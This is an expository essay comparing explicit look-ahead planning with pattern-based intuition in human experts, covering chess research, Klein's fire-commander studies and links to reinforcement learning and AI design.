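# When explicit planning beats trained intuition in human experts, and what that suggests about AI

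## What planning and trained intuition are

A skilled person making a choice can act on what comes to mind or work out where each option would lead. Psychologists have studied this contrast for about a century, first in rats running mazes and later in chess players, physicians and fire commanders. Either approach can succeed or fail, depending largely on how closely the present case resembles earlier ones and how well the person can predict what will follow. AI researchers now study the same contrast in computer programs, which can also choose in either way.

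### Trained intuition

Trained intuition, or recognition, is a judgment or action that comes to mind directly because the situation matches patterns learned from experience. In *Expertise and Intuition*, Gobet and Chassy give the examples of a radiologist who diagnoses a disease almost instantly and a chess grandmaster who sees the good move straight away. They write that such decisions are right most of the time on routine problems.

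The psychologist and economist Herbert Simon offered the best-known explanation. In his account, experts have the same narrow attention and small short-term memory as novices, but over years of practice they learn a large store of patterns, each tied to a possible action. For instance, a certain arrangement of pawns in front of the king may bring to mind a bishop sacrifice. The player first found that idea through slow analysis and now recalls it at once. As Gobet and Chassy point out, a move recalled this way is often good in similar positions, but it may not be the best move in the current one.

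Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward, has a word for a whole set of such pairings. A policy is a learned mapping from situations to actions, and using it takes no look-ahead. (Some textbooks use the word more widely, for any way of choosing, search included.)

### Planning

Planning, or look-ahead search, means using an internal model to work out what each candidate action would lead to, then choosing by comparing the results. The internal model is whatever a person or program uses to predict how the world will respond. In lecture slides on reinforcement learning, Machado describes it as something that takes a situation and an action and predicts the next situation and reward. A commuter's mental map of the town is an internal model. The commuter can use it to find a route they have never driven, which they couldn't do from remembered routes alone.

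Researchers usually picture planning as searching a decision tree, with the present situation at the root and a branch for every action. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) note in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* that the number of paths grows exponentially, because *N* decisions with *K* options each give *K*^*N* sequences. Four decisions with 30 options each give 810,000. People therefore drop unpromising branches early, stop searching at some depth, and estimate the value of what lies beyond it.

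Mental simulation is narrower than planning. It means imagining how one course of action would unfold, to see whether it would work. A driver who pictures the van going through a narrow gate is simulating, though he may have no other option to compare. Gary Klein's study of fire commanders made this kind of check famous. It is a borderline case of planning because it uses an internal model to look ahead, but only tests whether one option is good enough and does not search for the best.

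### A two-step example

Suppose a commuter can take the bridge (action A) or the back road (action B). Over many mornings, the bridge has usually been worth 8 points, counting time and comfort, and the back road 5, so the commuter tends to choose A out of habit.

This morning the far side of the bridge is closed. The first stretch of the route looks the same as always, so looking one step ahead doesn't reveal the closure. Looking two steps ahead shows that A will yield 2 today, while B still yields 5. The planner takes B and gets 3 more points than someone who follows habit. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes a similar case, in which people sometimes plan a new route to work around the construction and sometimes follow the old one anyway.

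Habit catches up slowly. If each trip moves the stored value of A a third of the way towards the latest result, one bad morning lowers it from 8 to 6, still above B's 5. The commuter switches only after a second bad morning lowers it to about 4.7. Dolan and Dayan (2013) explain in *Goals and Habits in the Brain* that stored values change only through direct experience, whereas a search of the tree gives a new answer as soon as the internal model changes.

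That advantage depends on the model being accurate. The planner had to know that the bridge was closed, perhaps from the radio. Otherwise the model would still include an open bridge, and looking two steps ahead would give A a value of 8, as habit did. If the radio was wrong and the bridge was open, the planner chose 5 points when 8 were available.

### Storing what planning has found

Learner drivers plan each manoeuvre. With practice, they start changing gear or dimming the lights automatically, as Gillan, Otto and colleagues describe in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (2015). Computer scientists call this amortisation, which means storing the results of past planning in a policy so that the planning need not be repeated.

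The saving can be very large. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) reports a test with a simulated humanoid body, in which the task was to find the movement with the highest estimated value. A learned policy answered in 0.65 milliseconds, about 1,000 times faster than solving the problem from scratch. (The slow method in that test was a numerical search over single actions, with no look-ahead through many steps, but the saving has the same source.)

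Trained intuition is prone to error in unusual cases, as with the commuter on the bridge. In *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality*, Dasgupta argues that people constantly reuse earlier computations and go wrong when the present problem is unlike the past ones, and that this explains a wide range of known human biases.

Amortisation also makes it harder to judge who is planning, because some of the work happens between choices. When rats rest or sleep, the brain cells that represent places replay paths through a maze, forwards and backwards. Dolan and Dayan discuss the suggestion that the planning system trains the habit system during this replay. A quick answer may therefore depend on a good deal of earlier planning.

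The question matters for AI because of this difference between stored and computed choices. Beren (2022), in *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization*, distinguishes systems that search for the best action each time from systems that apply a learned mapping, and expects the two to differ in safety. With enough computing power, a planner's behaviour can diverge arbitrarily far from its earlier behaviour. It will take an action nobody has seen it take before if its model predicts that the action leads to the outcome it is built to reach. A system that applies learned responses is more likely to act much as it did in training, whether or not this suits the new case. Many real systems combine the two. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, ran a search guided by learned networks. Studying human experts gives only indirect evidence about whether very capable AI will need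 explicit planning.

### Deliberation and the two "systems"

Deliberation is any slow, conscious thinking before a choice, and planning is one kind of deliberation. A student checking a sum, a tenant comparing flats by rent and size, and a bank clerk applying a credit formula are all deliberating, but none of them has to trace a chain of actions and consequences, as a planner does.

Only some of the findings on deliberation in experts are evidence about planning, because much of the research studies thinking in general. Experimenters give people more time, or tell them to reflect, and accuracy rises or stays the same. If it rises, the cause may be look-ahead, but it may equally be that a physician noticed a symptom they had missed the first time. Paul Meehl's comparisons of clinicians with statistical formulas are even less relevant to planning, since the formulas involve no look-ahead.

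Psychologists' terms System 1 and System 2, which Daniel Kahneman made widely known, are only a rough guide to the difference between trained intuition and planning. System 1 is fast, automatic and effortless, while System 2 is slow, conscious and effortful. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* sets out the usual correspondence, in which System 1 corresponds to habit and System 2 to goal-directed choice, meaning choosing actions for their expected outcomes. But System 2 covers checking and rule-following as well as planning, and skilled work rarely relies on one system alone.

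Chess players combine planning and intuition. Gobet and Chassy stress that, in Simon's theory, players recognize patterns both in the position on the board and in every position they imagine while looking ahead. This recognition helps them choose which moves to consider and judge how good the position is where their search ends. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a formal version called plan-until-habit, in which a person searches to a certain depth and then relies on stored values for everything beyond it. In the bridge example, a person could look two steps down each road and then rely on experience for the rest of the trip.

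*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of planning that resembles recognition. In its network of simulated neurons, separate groups represent different moments in the future, and the connections between groups encode which places are adjacent. Given the present location and the places where reward will appear, the activity settles into a whole path at once, with no step-by-step search. This counts as planning because a change in the rewards changes the path without any new learning. The paper presents it as a complement to search, suited to familiar surroundings. Simulations and recordings from mice and monkeys that were remembering sequences support the theory, but nobody has yet shown that human experts plan this way.

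### How researchers tell the processes apart

Nobody can watch a person plan. Researchers have to infer it, and each of their methods has a characteristic weakness.

The oldest method is to have experts think aloud. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players chess positions and asked them to say what they were thinking as they chose a move. The transcripts show which moves a player considered and how far ahead the player looked, but they reveal much less about recognition. In the theory that Gobet and Chassy defend, people are conscious of what they hold in short-term memory and in the mind's eye, but not of the process that put it there. A transcript is therefore likely to make experts look more analytical than they are.

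By contrast, if planning is slow and recognition fast, a tight time limit should impair planning and leave recognition mostly intact. A distracting task such as counting backwards should do the same. But this assumes that a fast choice involves no planning, which may be wrong. Kuperwajs and colleagues review brain recordings in which one form of simulation took about 800 milliseconds per step and another had only 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps. Even at the slower pace, five seconds would be enough for six steps. A time limit also leaves less time for checking, so a drop in quality does not by itself show that the player lost look-ahead.

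A third approach is to write down several models of how people might choose and see which one best predicts their actual choices. The standard laboratory case is the two-step task. A participant picks one of two symbols. Each symbol usually leads to its own second stage and occasionally to the other symbol's, where a second pick may win money. Two strategies can be told apart when a rare transition ends in a win. Someone who repeats whatever won money will pick the same first symbol again, while someone with an internal model will tend to switch, because the other symbol is more likely to lead back to the winning stage. Participants in the original study used a mixture of both strategies.

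Later work has challenged that interpretation in two ways. Some researchers argue that a more elaborate kind of habit learning can produce choices that look like planning, and others argue that people who seem to act from habit are planning with a mistaken idea of the task. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* treats this as a central difficulty of the field, since several strategies coexist in the brain and often produce the same behaviour. A good fit shows only that one model fit the behaviour better than the others tested, which may not have included the true process.

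Animal researchers have a more direct test, which others have adapted for people. They train a subject to act for a reward, make the reward unattractive (for example, by feeding the subject that food until it wants no more), and see whether the action continues. A goal-directed subject stops. In one human study that Dolan and Dayan describe, people with little training lost interest in the action once its reward lost value, while people with extensive training carried on. The test fails if the reward never lost its appeal. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that researchers then mistake goal-directed actions for habits.

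Outside the laboratory, researchers mostly rely on retrospective interviews, in which an expert goes back over a real incident decision by decision. This is often the only way to study decisions made during a fire or a battle. However, once people know the outcome, they tend to remember events as more orderly than they were, and experts may forget an option they considered for only half a second. The incidents that people remember well enough to discuss are also unlikely to be typical.

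### Elo ratings and plies

Research on games has two units of its own. The first, the Elo rating, is named after the physicist Arpad Elo and measures playing strength. Only the difference between two ratings has meaning, and it predicts results. A player's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw one half, is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400)).

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. After each game, the ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. If the maximum change is 20 points per game, a player who beats someone rated 200 points higher gains about 15. In chess, the grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500. Ratings from separate pools of players, such as a website and the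 international federation, are not directly comparable, because each scale depends on who has played whom.

The second unit is the ply, one turn by one player. Chess players count a turn by each side as one full move, so a player who sees three full moves ahead is looking six plies deep. Depth in plies doesn't measure how many alternatives the player considers. With 30 legal moves in each position, a complete search two plies deep covers 900 sequences, and a complete search four plies deep covers the 810,000 in the earlier example. A human player who reports looking six plies ahead has followed a handful of lines to that depth and ignored nearly all the others.

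## How experts find a good option without comparing alternatives

A chess player who follows only a handful of lines has to pick them before the search starts, and a fire commander often acts without searching at all. The usual explanation for how both find a good option is memory for patterns. Psychologists developed this explanation in most detail for chess, and Gary Klein later built a model of decision making on the same idea after interviewing firefighters.

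### Chunks and templates

In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it on an empty board. Masters could rebuild a position from a real game almost perfectly, while weak players placed only a few pieces correctly. When the pieces were arranged at random, most of the masters' advantage disappeared, so it could not have come from a better general memory. Chase and Simon concluded that masters see the board in chunks, familiar groups of pieces that each take up one place in short-term memory. For example, a master can remember a castled king, its rook and the three pawns in front of it as one chunk, while a beginner has to remember five separate pieces.

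Many chunks also bring a possible move to mind, as in the example of the pawns and the bishop sacrifice. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), Simon describes human problem solving as a mixture of selective search and the recognition of familiar cues. He defines intuition as nothing more than recognition. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer.

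De Groot objected that intuition also combines known elements into new solutions, which simple recall can't do. Other critics pointed out that Chase and Simon's chunks were too small to hold what masters know, and that masters commit positions to long-term memory faster than the theory allowed. Fernand Gobet and Simon responded with template theory, in which a chunk that a player meets often grows into a template with a fixed core and some open slots. The core might be the pawn structure of a common opening, with slots for the pieces whose squares vary from game to game.

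A computer program called CHREST implements much of the theory. It moves a simulated eye across positions from master games and builds its own store of chunks. The time settings Gobet and Chassy give for it explain how slow learning can lead to fast use. CHREST takes about 8 seconds to form a new chunk, but only a few hundred milliseconds to recognize an old one and a quarter of a second to fill a slot in a template. It reproduces masters' recall and eye movements quite closely. Its average fixation lasts 272 milliseconds, compared with 260 for human masters. These results are good evidence about perception and memory, but they don't test whether recognition alone can choose a good move.

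A related program, CHUMP, came closer to such a test. It learned which moves went with which patterns in master games and then played by pattern alone. Any real position contains several patterns, which may suggest different moves, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had complained that Simon's theory offered no way to choose among them. CHUMP chose by a kind of vote, counting how many patterns suggested a move and how often that move had accompanied them in training. It played weakly, which Gobet and Chassy blame on its lack of look-ahead. But they also note that it had learned only a small part of what chess experts know, so we can't attribute its weakness to the lack of look-ahead alone.

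Chess masters also use patterns to evaluate positions. A master may recognize a position as comfortable for White without working out why, and can then stop analysing it. Gobet (1997), in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, examined how templates and look-ahead work together. A player with more templates can search deeper, because candidate moves come to mind automatically and the imagined board is easier to keep track of. But that player also needs to search less, because they can evaluate familiar positions by recognizing them. In simulations that included both effects, depth of search still rose with skill.

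Some of this knowledge is more abstract than an arrangement of pieces. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes work by David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang, who argue that familiar patterns can't fully explain experts' superior memory. One example of more abstract knowledge is the "bad bishop", a bishop stuck on the same colour of square as several pawns. Two positions that look nothing alike can both contain one. If experts recognize ideas of this kind, their intuition may carry over to positions that look new but contain a familiar idea.

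### The recognition-primed decision model

In 1985 Klein and two colleagues, working for the US Army, set out to learn how fire commanders make decisions under extreme time pressure. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports that the commanders they interviewed usually considered one option and carried it out. The researchers had expected commanders to save time by comparing only two options, and had thought even that hypothesis radical. From the interviews they developed the recognition-primed decision model, in which an expert recognizes a situation as typical and takes the first plausible action. *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997) describes three versions of the model, for increasingly difficult situations.

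In the simplest case, the expert matches the situation directly to a familiar one and acts. One commander was walking around a burning factory to assess it when he saw fire coming through a wall. He stopped and ordered his crew to train their hoses on that spot. In the model, an expert who recognizes a situation knows which cues to watch, which goals are realistic, what should happen next and what to do. The expert can then check his understanding of the situation by watching whether what he expects actually happens. At a fire in a plastics factory, the commander knew that the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was reaching the heart of the fire. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside.

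When the situation is unclear, the expert has to diagnose it. Klein found that people often do this by building a story that accounts for the evidence, and may weigh two stories against each other. At an apartment building, a commander found a laundry chute in flames and sent a hose to the second floor to stop the fire from above. He then learned that the fire had passed the third floor, and saw smoke coming from the eaves at the front. He pictured how it must have climbed the chute to the top, hit the ceiling and spread along the hall. His aim then changed from putting out the fire to getting people out, and he called for more crews. He had to deliberate about what was happening, but once he knew, he saw what to do without comparing options.

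Experts sometimes act because a situation doesn't match what they expect, before they can explain what is wrong. A firefighter led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what seemed to be the source of the fire, with little effect. He noticed that the room was very hot and strangely quiet, and ordered everyone out without knowing why. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the source of the fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the combination of heat, quiet and the water's weak effect didn't fit the pattern of earlier fires.

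In the most demanding version of the model, the expert also mentally simulates a typical action. If it seems to work, the expert goes ahead. If a problem appears, the expert tries to fix the action, and moves to the next most typical one only if the fix fails.

Klein and colleagues describe a rescue in which a commander went through this cycle several times in under a minute. A semi-conscious woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was lying face down across the supports of a road sign, with two firefighters holding her. The standard harness fastens at the front. The commander imagined turning her over to attach it and saw that this would endanger her and the crew, while attaching it from behind would strain her back. He then considered a rescue strap, but it raised the same difficulties, and he could not think of another way to use it that was simple enough to explain to his crew. Finally,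 he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder. It fastens from behind with one buckle, so he sent for it.

The rescue shows why mental simulation counts as a narrow form of planning. If the woman had been lying face up, the ordinary harness would probably have worked in the commander's simulation, whereas if he had acted from habit alone, he would have used it either way. But he never compared the options with each other, and stopped at the first that seemed good enough, which Simon called satisficing.

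Klein argues that imagining one option in detail can be better than picking from a list, because it gives the expert a chance to improve the option. The way the rescue ended suggests what can go wrong. Firefighters wear ladder belts over thick coats, so the belt was too big for the slender woman. She slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander had left the belt's size out of his mental simulation. He also realized afterwards that he could have secured her with a rope tied to her wrists, which he hadn't considered because firefighters no longer regarded ropes as important rescue tools. He needed a wider search to find that option, since comparing the ones he already had in mind would not have produced it.

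### The fire study and the pumping station fire

Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 officers, who had an average of 23 years of experience. Each officer described at least one challenging incident from start to finish, and the interviewers went back over it decision by decision. The interviews covered 32 incidents with 156 decision points. The officers made about 78% of these decisions in under a minute, by their own estimates.

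| How the decision was made | Pumping station fire | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the situation to earlier experience | 10 (45%) | 117 (87%) | 127 |
| Comparing options | 8 (36%) | 10 (7%) | 18 |
| Constructing a new option | 4 (18%) | 7 (5%) | 11 |
| All decisions | 22 | 134 | 156 |

Matching therefore accounted for 127 of the 156 decisions, or 81%, and comparison for just under 12%. In nearly all the matches, the officer used a prototype, a general picture of a kind of fire, built up from many similar fires. Officers recalled a particular event in only three of the matches. In one, a commander moved a crowd back because he remembered a billboard falling from a burning building.

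Even when officers did compare options, the comparison was simple. One officer, who had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away, chose a hand ladder instead of the remains of the staircase because the ladder was safer. Klein and colleagues found no case in which an officer scored several options on a full list of criteria, the method decision theorists of the time recommended.

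The overall figures hide a large difference between the pumping station fire and the rest. On a Christmas Eve, a tank of crude oil ruptured and ignited at a pipeline station, with a wind chill of −40 degrees Fahrenheit and a wall of flame over 50 feet high. Fire departments from six small towns responded. The site had no hydrants and very little foam, other tanks seemed ready to catch fire, and nobody there had fought anything like it. The crews compared options in 8 of their 22 decisions and had to construct a new option in 4 more. (The text of the study says that they deliberated over roughly 59% of these decisions, but its table gives 8 of 22, which is 36%.)

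This fits the idea that experts turn to deliberation when they run out of familiar patterns. Klein and colleagues write that the fire chiefs were reduced to the level of novices. But the crews also had far more time than at an ordinary fire, and they made most of the deliberated decisions in group meetings, where people have to state options aloud to agree on one. The study can't separate the effects of unfamiliarity, extra time and group discussion.

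All this deliberation did not put the fire out. The crews repeatedly failed to smother one burning tank with foam, and they set aside the third day just to plan. A team of supposed experts from an oil company failed too. The turning point came when another company sent two specialists who, according to the local chiefs, knew at once what to do and where to get the equipment. The fire was under control after seven days. The crews had deliberated because they lacked the right experience, but deliberation did not make up for it. The specialists had that experience, so they could rely on recognition.

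Klein and colleagues presented their interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model. The interviews relied on memory, and 11 of the 32 incidents had happened more than three years earlier. The researchers tried to avoid leading the officers towards the answer they wanted by asking first about options and reasons, and turning to other explanations only when the officers had none to give. The officers insisted that they had not been choosing between alternatives, but they could have considered options briefly and forgotten them.

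The counts also depend on what the researchers took to be a decision. They counted any moment when the officer could reasonably have done something else, even if the officer hadn't seen it as a choice. When officers could think of no alternative, the interviewers suggested one, sometimes one that only a novice would consider. Counting more of these moments raises the share of decisions made by recognition. Classifying the decisions also took judgment, and the team never formally tested whether two coders working separately would agree. Instead, colleagues read and criticized each other's analyses.

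Most importantly, the study did not measure whether the decisions were good. Klein and colleagues say plainly that they were interested in how officers decided and not in whether they were right, and they found errors of judgment in some incidents. An officer can recognize a situation quickly, feel certain and be wrong. (Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman on when such confidence deserves trust.)

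Later studies found the same pattern in other occupations. Klein reports that the model accounted for between 50% and 95% of the decisions made by experienced people in several fields, including tank platoon leaders, design engineers, and urban and wildland firefighters. In real air-defence incidents on US Navy cruisers, officers compared options less than 5% of the time. Klein's group did much of this work, but other teams found similar results with flight crews and British Army officers. High coverage is fairly easy to achieve because the model includes both instant reactions and careful mental simulation. Its claim about the quality of the first option is easier to test.

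### How good the first option is

According to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, the model's most critical assertion is that experience lets people think of a plausible option first. If that were false, taking the first option would save time but lead to many bad decisions.

In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) tested whether the first move a skilled player thinks of tends to be good. They asked 16 skilled players to think aloud while searching for a good move in each of four difficult positions, and noted the first move each player mentioned. Grandmasters who had analysed the same positions judged only 20 of the 124 legal moves (16%) to be worth playing, but 41 of the players' 64 first moves (64%) were among those 20.

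The players' first ideas were much better than chance, but that is a low standard in chess, where most legal moves are pointless and even a modest player ignores them. The grandmasters had rejected more than a third of the first moves. The comparison also doesn't show whether a player's first idea was better than their second or third, which matters to anyone deciding whether to keep thinking.

*Take The First* (Johnson and Raab, 2003) describes a heuristic in which an experienced person thinks of options roughly in order of quality, stops after a few, and picks the first. If options do come in that order, thinking of more can lead to a worse choice, because each new option tends to be worse than the last and the person may switch to it. Johnson and Raab studied handball players, who had to come up with options for an attack and then choose among them. Experts chose their first option more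 than 60% of the time.

Another handball study, *When to blink and when to think*, divided 54 players by whether they preferred intuition or deliberation. The intuitive players made faster and better choices. But the experts were more intuitive than the other players, so skill may explain much of the difference. The result is weak support for advising less experienced players to trust their first idea.

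Recent chess experiments suggest that whether players think of their best moves first depends on skill. Medvegy and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, gave 34 players four positions. The players had 15 seconds to write down a move and 45 more to add other candidates, and grandmasters then rated the moves from 1 to 5. In the strongest group, rated about 2400 Elo and above, the first move was better than the second and third. The order made no reliable difference in the two weaker groups, even though one had an average rating of 2227, well above an ordinary club player's. The strongest players also listed slightly more moves than the others, though the difference could have been chance, whereas the heuristic would suggest that they stop sooner.

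In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 92 less skilled players. These players thought of 2.2 moves on average and chose their first in only 37.3% of cases. Their first moves scored a little higher than their later ones, but not reliably. Raab, who helped propose the heuristic, and his colleagues conclude that it becomes dependable only at higher expertise.

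That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The strongest group in the 2022 experiment had only ten players, and both experiments used the same four positions. The researchers chose those positions because each offered several reasonable moves, which makes it harder for any first idea to stand out. The two experiments do show that being good at chess does not guarantee that a player's first idea is the best one. A player can know enough patterns to think of sensible moves, but those patterns can be too coarse to rank the moves correctly.

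### When Klein recommends comparing options

Klein suggested that acting on recognition suits experienced people who are short of time and working in conditions that keep changing, with goals that are hard to define. Comparing options makes more sense for people who are new to the task or have plenty of time. It also makes sense when they must justify the choice to others, settle a disagreement between colleagues with different priorities, find the best option rather than a workable one, or deal with a problem that takes a lot of calculation.

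He gives the example of the Denver police department, where an explicit comparison worked well for choosing a type of bullet. The department had time, the problem stayed the same while people thought about it, and the choice had to satisfy both police officers and citizens. No one had enough experience choosing bullets for a city to recognize the answer.

Klein offered the list as speculation, and the fire study had not tested it. Its items favour comparison for different reasons. A committee that has to defend its choice needs a record of what it considered, even if the record does not improve the decision. In the Denver case, people had to weigh criteria against each other but had little need to trace a chain of actions and responses. Look-ahead is more useful when it matters to find the best option and the consequences have to be calculated. Tournament chess meets both conditions, even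 for grandmasters.

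## What looking ahead adds in chess and similar games

In a classical tournament game, a grandmaster has about three minutes per move, enough to work out several lines of play. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1940s about how much of a strong player's advantage comes from that work. Both sides accept that masters recognize more patterns and also calculate, but some think they win mainly through recognition, while others think they win mainly because they calculate more and judge the results better. Researchers have tried to settle the dispute by recording what players consider and by limiting their thinking time.

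### De Groot's grandmasters and Holding's objection

De Groot's transcripts showed that players follow a candidate move for a few plies, break off, and come back later to look further or to try a different reply. De Groot called this progressive deepening. Players rarely examine each candidate only once and then compare the results. For example, a player may find that a sacrifice fails because a knight can return to defend, look at other moves, and then go back to the sacrifice to see whether it works after chasing the knight away.

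De Groot's best-known finding was that his grandmasters, who were among the strongest players in the world, looked at about as many positions, and about as far ahead, as players roughly 400 Elo points weaker. They seldom considered more than 100 continuations before choosing a move. But they found better moves, decided sooner and understood the position faster. According to De Groot, the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. De Groot concluded that the key to chess skill was perception, trained by years of practice.

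*Expert and "novice" problem solving strategies in chess* (Gobet, McLeod and Bilalić, 2008) describes the weaker players in this comparison as candidate masters, who are still very good, so the result doesn't show how experts differ from beginners.

The psychologist Dennis Holding thought De Groot had tested too few players to detect a real difference in search. His 1985 theory, SEEK (search, evaluation and knowledge), holds that strong players look further ahead and judge the resulting positions more accurately, using general knowledge of chess rather than memory for particular patterns. An experiment he ran with Robert Reynolds seemed to support this. They showed players random positions for a few seconds. The stronger players remembered these no better than the weaker ones, but found better moves when given time to search. Holding argued that familiar patterns could hardly have suggested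 those moves, since the positions contained so few of them.

In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, Gobet and Simon (1998) reply that players also recognize patterns in the positions they imagine. After a few moves, a random position may contain something familiar, and a memory test on the starting position wouldn't reveal this. They add that SEEK doesn't explain how a player knows which lines to search. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the pattern theory harder to test, because recognition could explain almost any advantage in search.

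They also cite experiments in which players did a second task while remembering positions or choosing moves. Players did worse when the second task occupied visual memory or general attention, but not when it occupied only speech. We should expect this if players need to keep an imagined board in mind. But the same tasks also disrupted memory for positions, so they interfere with more than look-ahead.

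### Repeating De Groot's experiment

*Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) reports a larger version of De Groot's experiment. Gobet gave 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four skill levels, one of De Groot's positions and up to 30 minutes to choose a move while thinking aloud.

| Average per player | Masters (2200–2450 Elo) | Experts (2000–2200) | Class A (1800–2000) | Class B (1600–1800) |
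|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions considered | 58.0 | 58.3 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Mean depth, in plies | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Different first moves considered | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Minutes spent getting oriented | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 |

Holding was right that stronger players look further ahead. Mean depth rose by about 0.6 plies for every 200 Elo points, close to the 0.5 that Neil Charness had found in 1981 with a generally weaker group. But the masters considered no more positions than the experts or the class A players. They concentrated on fewer first moves and examined about 18 positions for each, compared with about 9 for class A players. They also returned to the same move more times in a row, as in De Groot's progressive deepening.

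The deepest line in the experiment, 23 plies, came from a class A player, whereas no master went beyond 14. Gobet suggests that the class A player couldn't judge the positions along the way, so he kept going until he reached an endgame simple enough to understand.

Gobet also estimated how much of the skill difference search could explain. Players' ratings accounted for 29.2% of the variation in the quality of the chosen moves, and still accounted for 17.6% after he allowed for search depth and the number of positions considered. Something other than the amount of search must explain the remaining 17.6%. It probably includes pattern recognition, but the experiment did not measure that directly.

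All of these figures come from one position, which may have been easy. A player who could judge the final positions correctly needed to look no more than nine plies ahead to see that White was winning. People who can solve a problem by considering 58 positions have no reason to consider 500, so the figures may be poor evidence of how much masters can search when they need to.

Campitelli and Gobet (2004), in *Adaptive expert decision making*, gave players more complex positions and found that skill had a strong effect on depth, speed of search and number of positions considered. Strong masters' figures were sometimes ten times those in earlier studies. Campitelli and Gobet conclude that previous research had vastly underestimated how much experts can search, and that players adapt their method to the problem. De Groot's finding therefore holds for the kind of position he used, but not for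 chess in general.

### Playing with less time

If strong players choose moves mainly by recognition, their moves should get only slightly worse when they have to play quickly. Klein and two colleagues tested this in 1988 by asking two grandmasters to rate moves from fast and normal games. The drop in quality was small, but the ratings were a poor measure because in normal games they did not distinguish masters from class B players, who are several hundred Elo points weaker.

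Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, analyzed matches in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a whole national team at once. He faced four to eight strong opponents, many of them grandmasters, and had far less time per move than in a tournament. Gobet and Simon found that he played only slightly below his usual strength and concluded that recognition mattered more than look-ahead.

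After adding four more matches, Gobet put Kasparov's median performance at 2682 Elo. Kasparov's official rating in those years was mostly between 2700 and 2800, so he performed roughly 100 points below it. That drop would cut his expected score against an opponent rated 100 points below his usual level from 0.64 to 0.5. This matters in a match, but very few players reached even 2682. The estimate is imprecise because the middle half of his results covered a range of about 200 points. The format also did not prevent him from looking a few plies ahead.

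Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst collected better data in 2003. They took games from six years of the Monaco tournament, where leading grandmasters played both rapid games and blindfold games, in which they couldn't see the position. They compared these with classical games between the same players. They checked the moves with a strong chess program and generally counted a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice.

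The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, 6.85 in rapid games and 7.63 in blindfold games. The classical games had reliably fewer blunders than the others, and the pattern held when Chabris and Hearst counted only larger mistakes. They called the effect of having less time substantial and argued from it that look-ahead is more important than Chase and Simon had claimed.

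In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Players had less than a sixth as much time per move in the rapid games but blundered only 36.5% more often. He would have expected a larger increase if skill depended mainly on search and players with a sixth of the time could examine only a sixth as many positions.

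This argument is weaker than it looks, because a theory based on search could also predict a modest increase in blunders. A player who considers three moves at every turn must examine three times as many positions to look one ply further ahead. Examining a sixth as many positions would therefore reduce that player's depth by only about 1.6 plies.

Counting blunders also misses the small errors that, as Gobet notes, more often add up to a loss for top players. The program was not sensitive enough to measure these. If slow thinking mainly prevents small errors, playing quickly does more harm than the 36.5% figure suggests. The extra blunders matter too, since in 40-move games each player would go from one blunder every five games to more than one every four.

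But Chabris and Hearst had no figures for weaker players, so they couldn't compare the loss with ordinary differences in skill. Gobet also points out that a few players may have made most of the blunders, and that one blunder can make another more likely. The data show that extra time helps even the best players avoid serious mistakes, but not how much of their strength comes from look-ahead.

In the blindfold games, grandmasters blundered about as often as they did in rapid games where they could see the board, which shows how well they can work with an imagined one. This matters for planning because a player who looks ahead is always thinking about positions that aren't on the board. However, players may have chosen safer moves when they couldn't see the board, which would have kept blunders down.

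In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Bruce Burns (2004) studied blitz chess, in which each player had five minutes for the whole game. Across three samples of tournaments, blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings, even though blitz allows less than 5% of the normal time. Burns took this as evidence that fast processes such as recognition explain most differences in skill.

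The 81% describes how players rank, and doesn't mean that fast play is 81% as good as slow play. Everyone could play much worse at blitz while the order stayed nearly the same. Players who calculate well in classical games may also be good at calculating quickly. Still, Burns's result makes it unlikely that the best players rank highest because of a talent that only appears when they have plenty of time.

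### First moves and final moves

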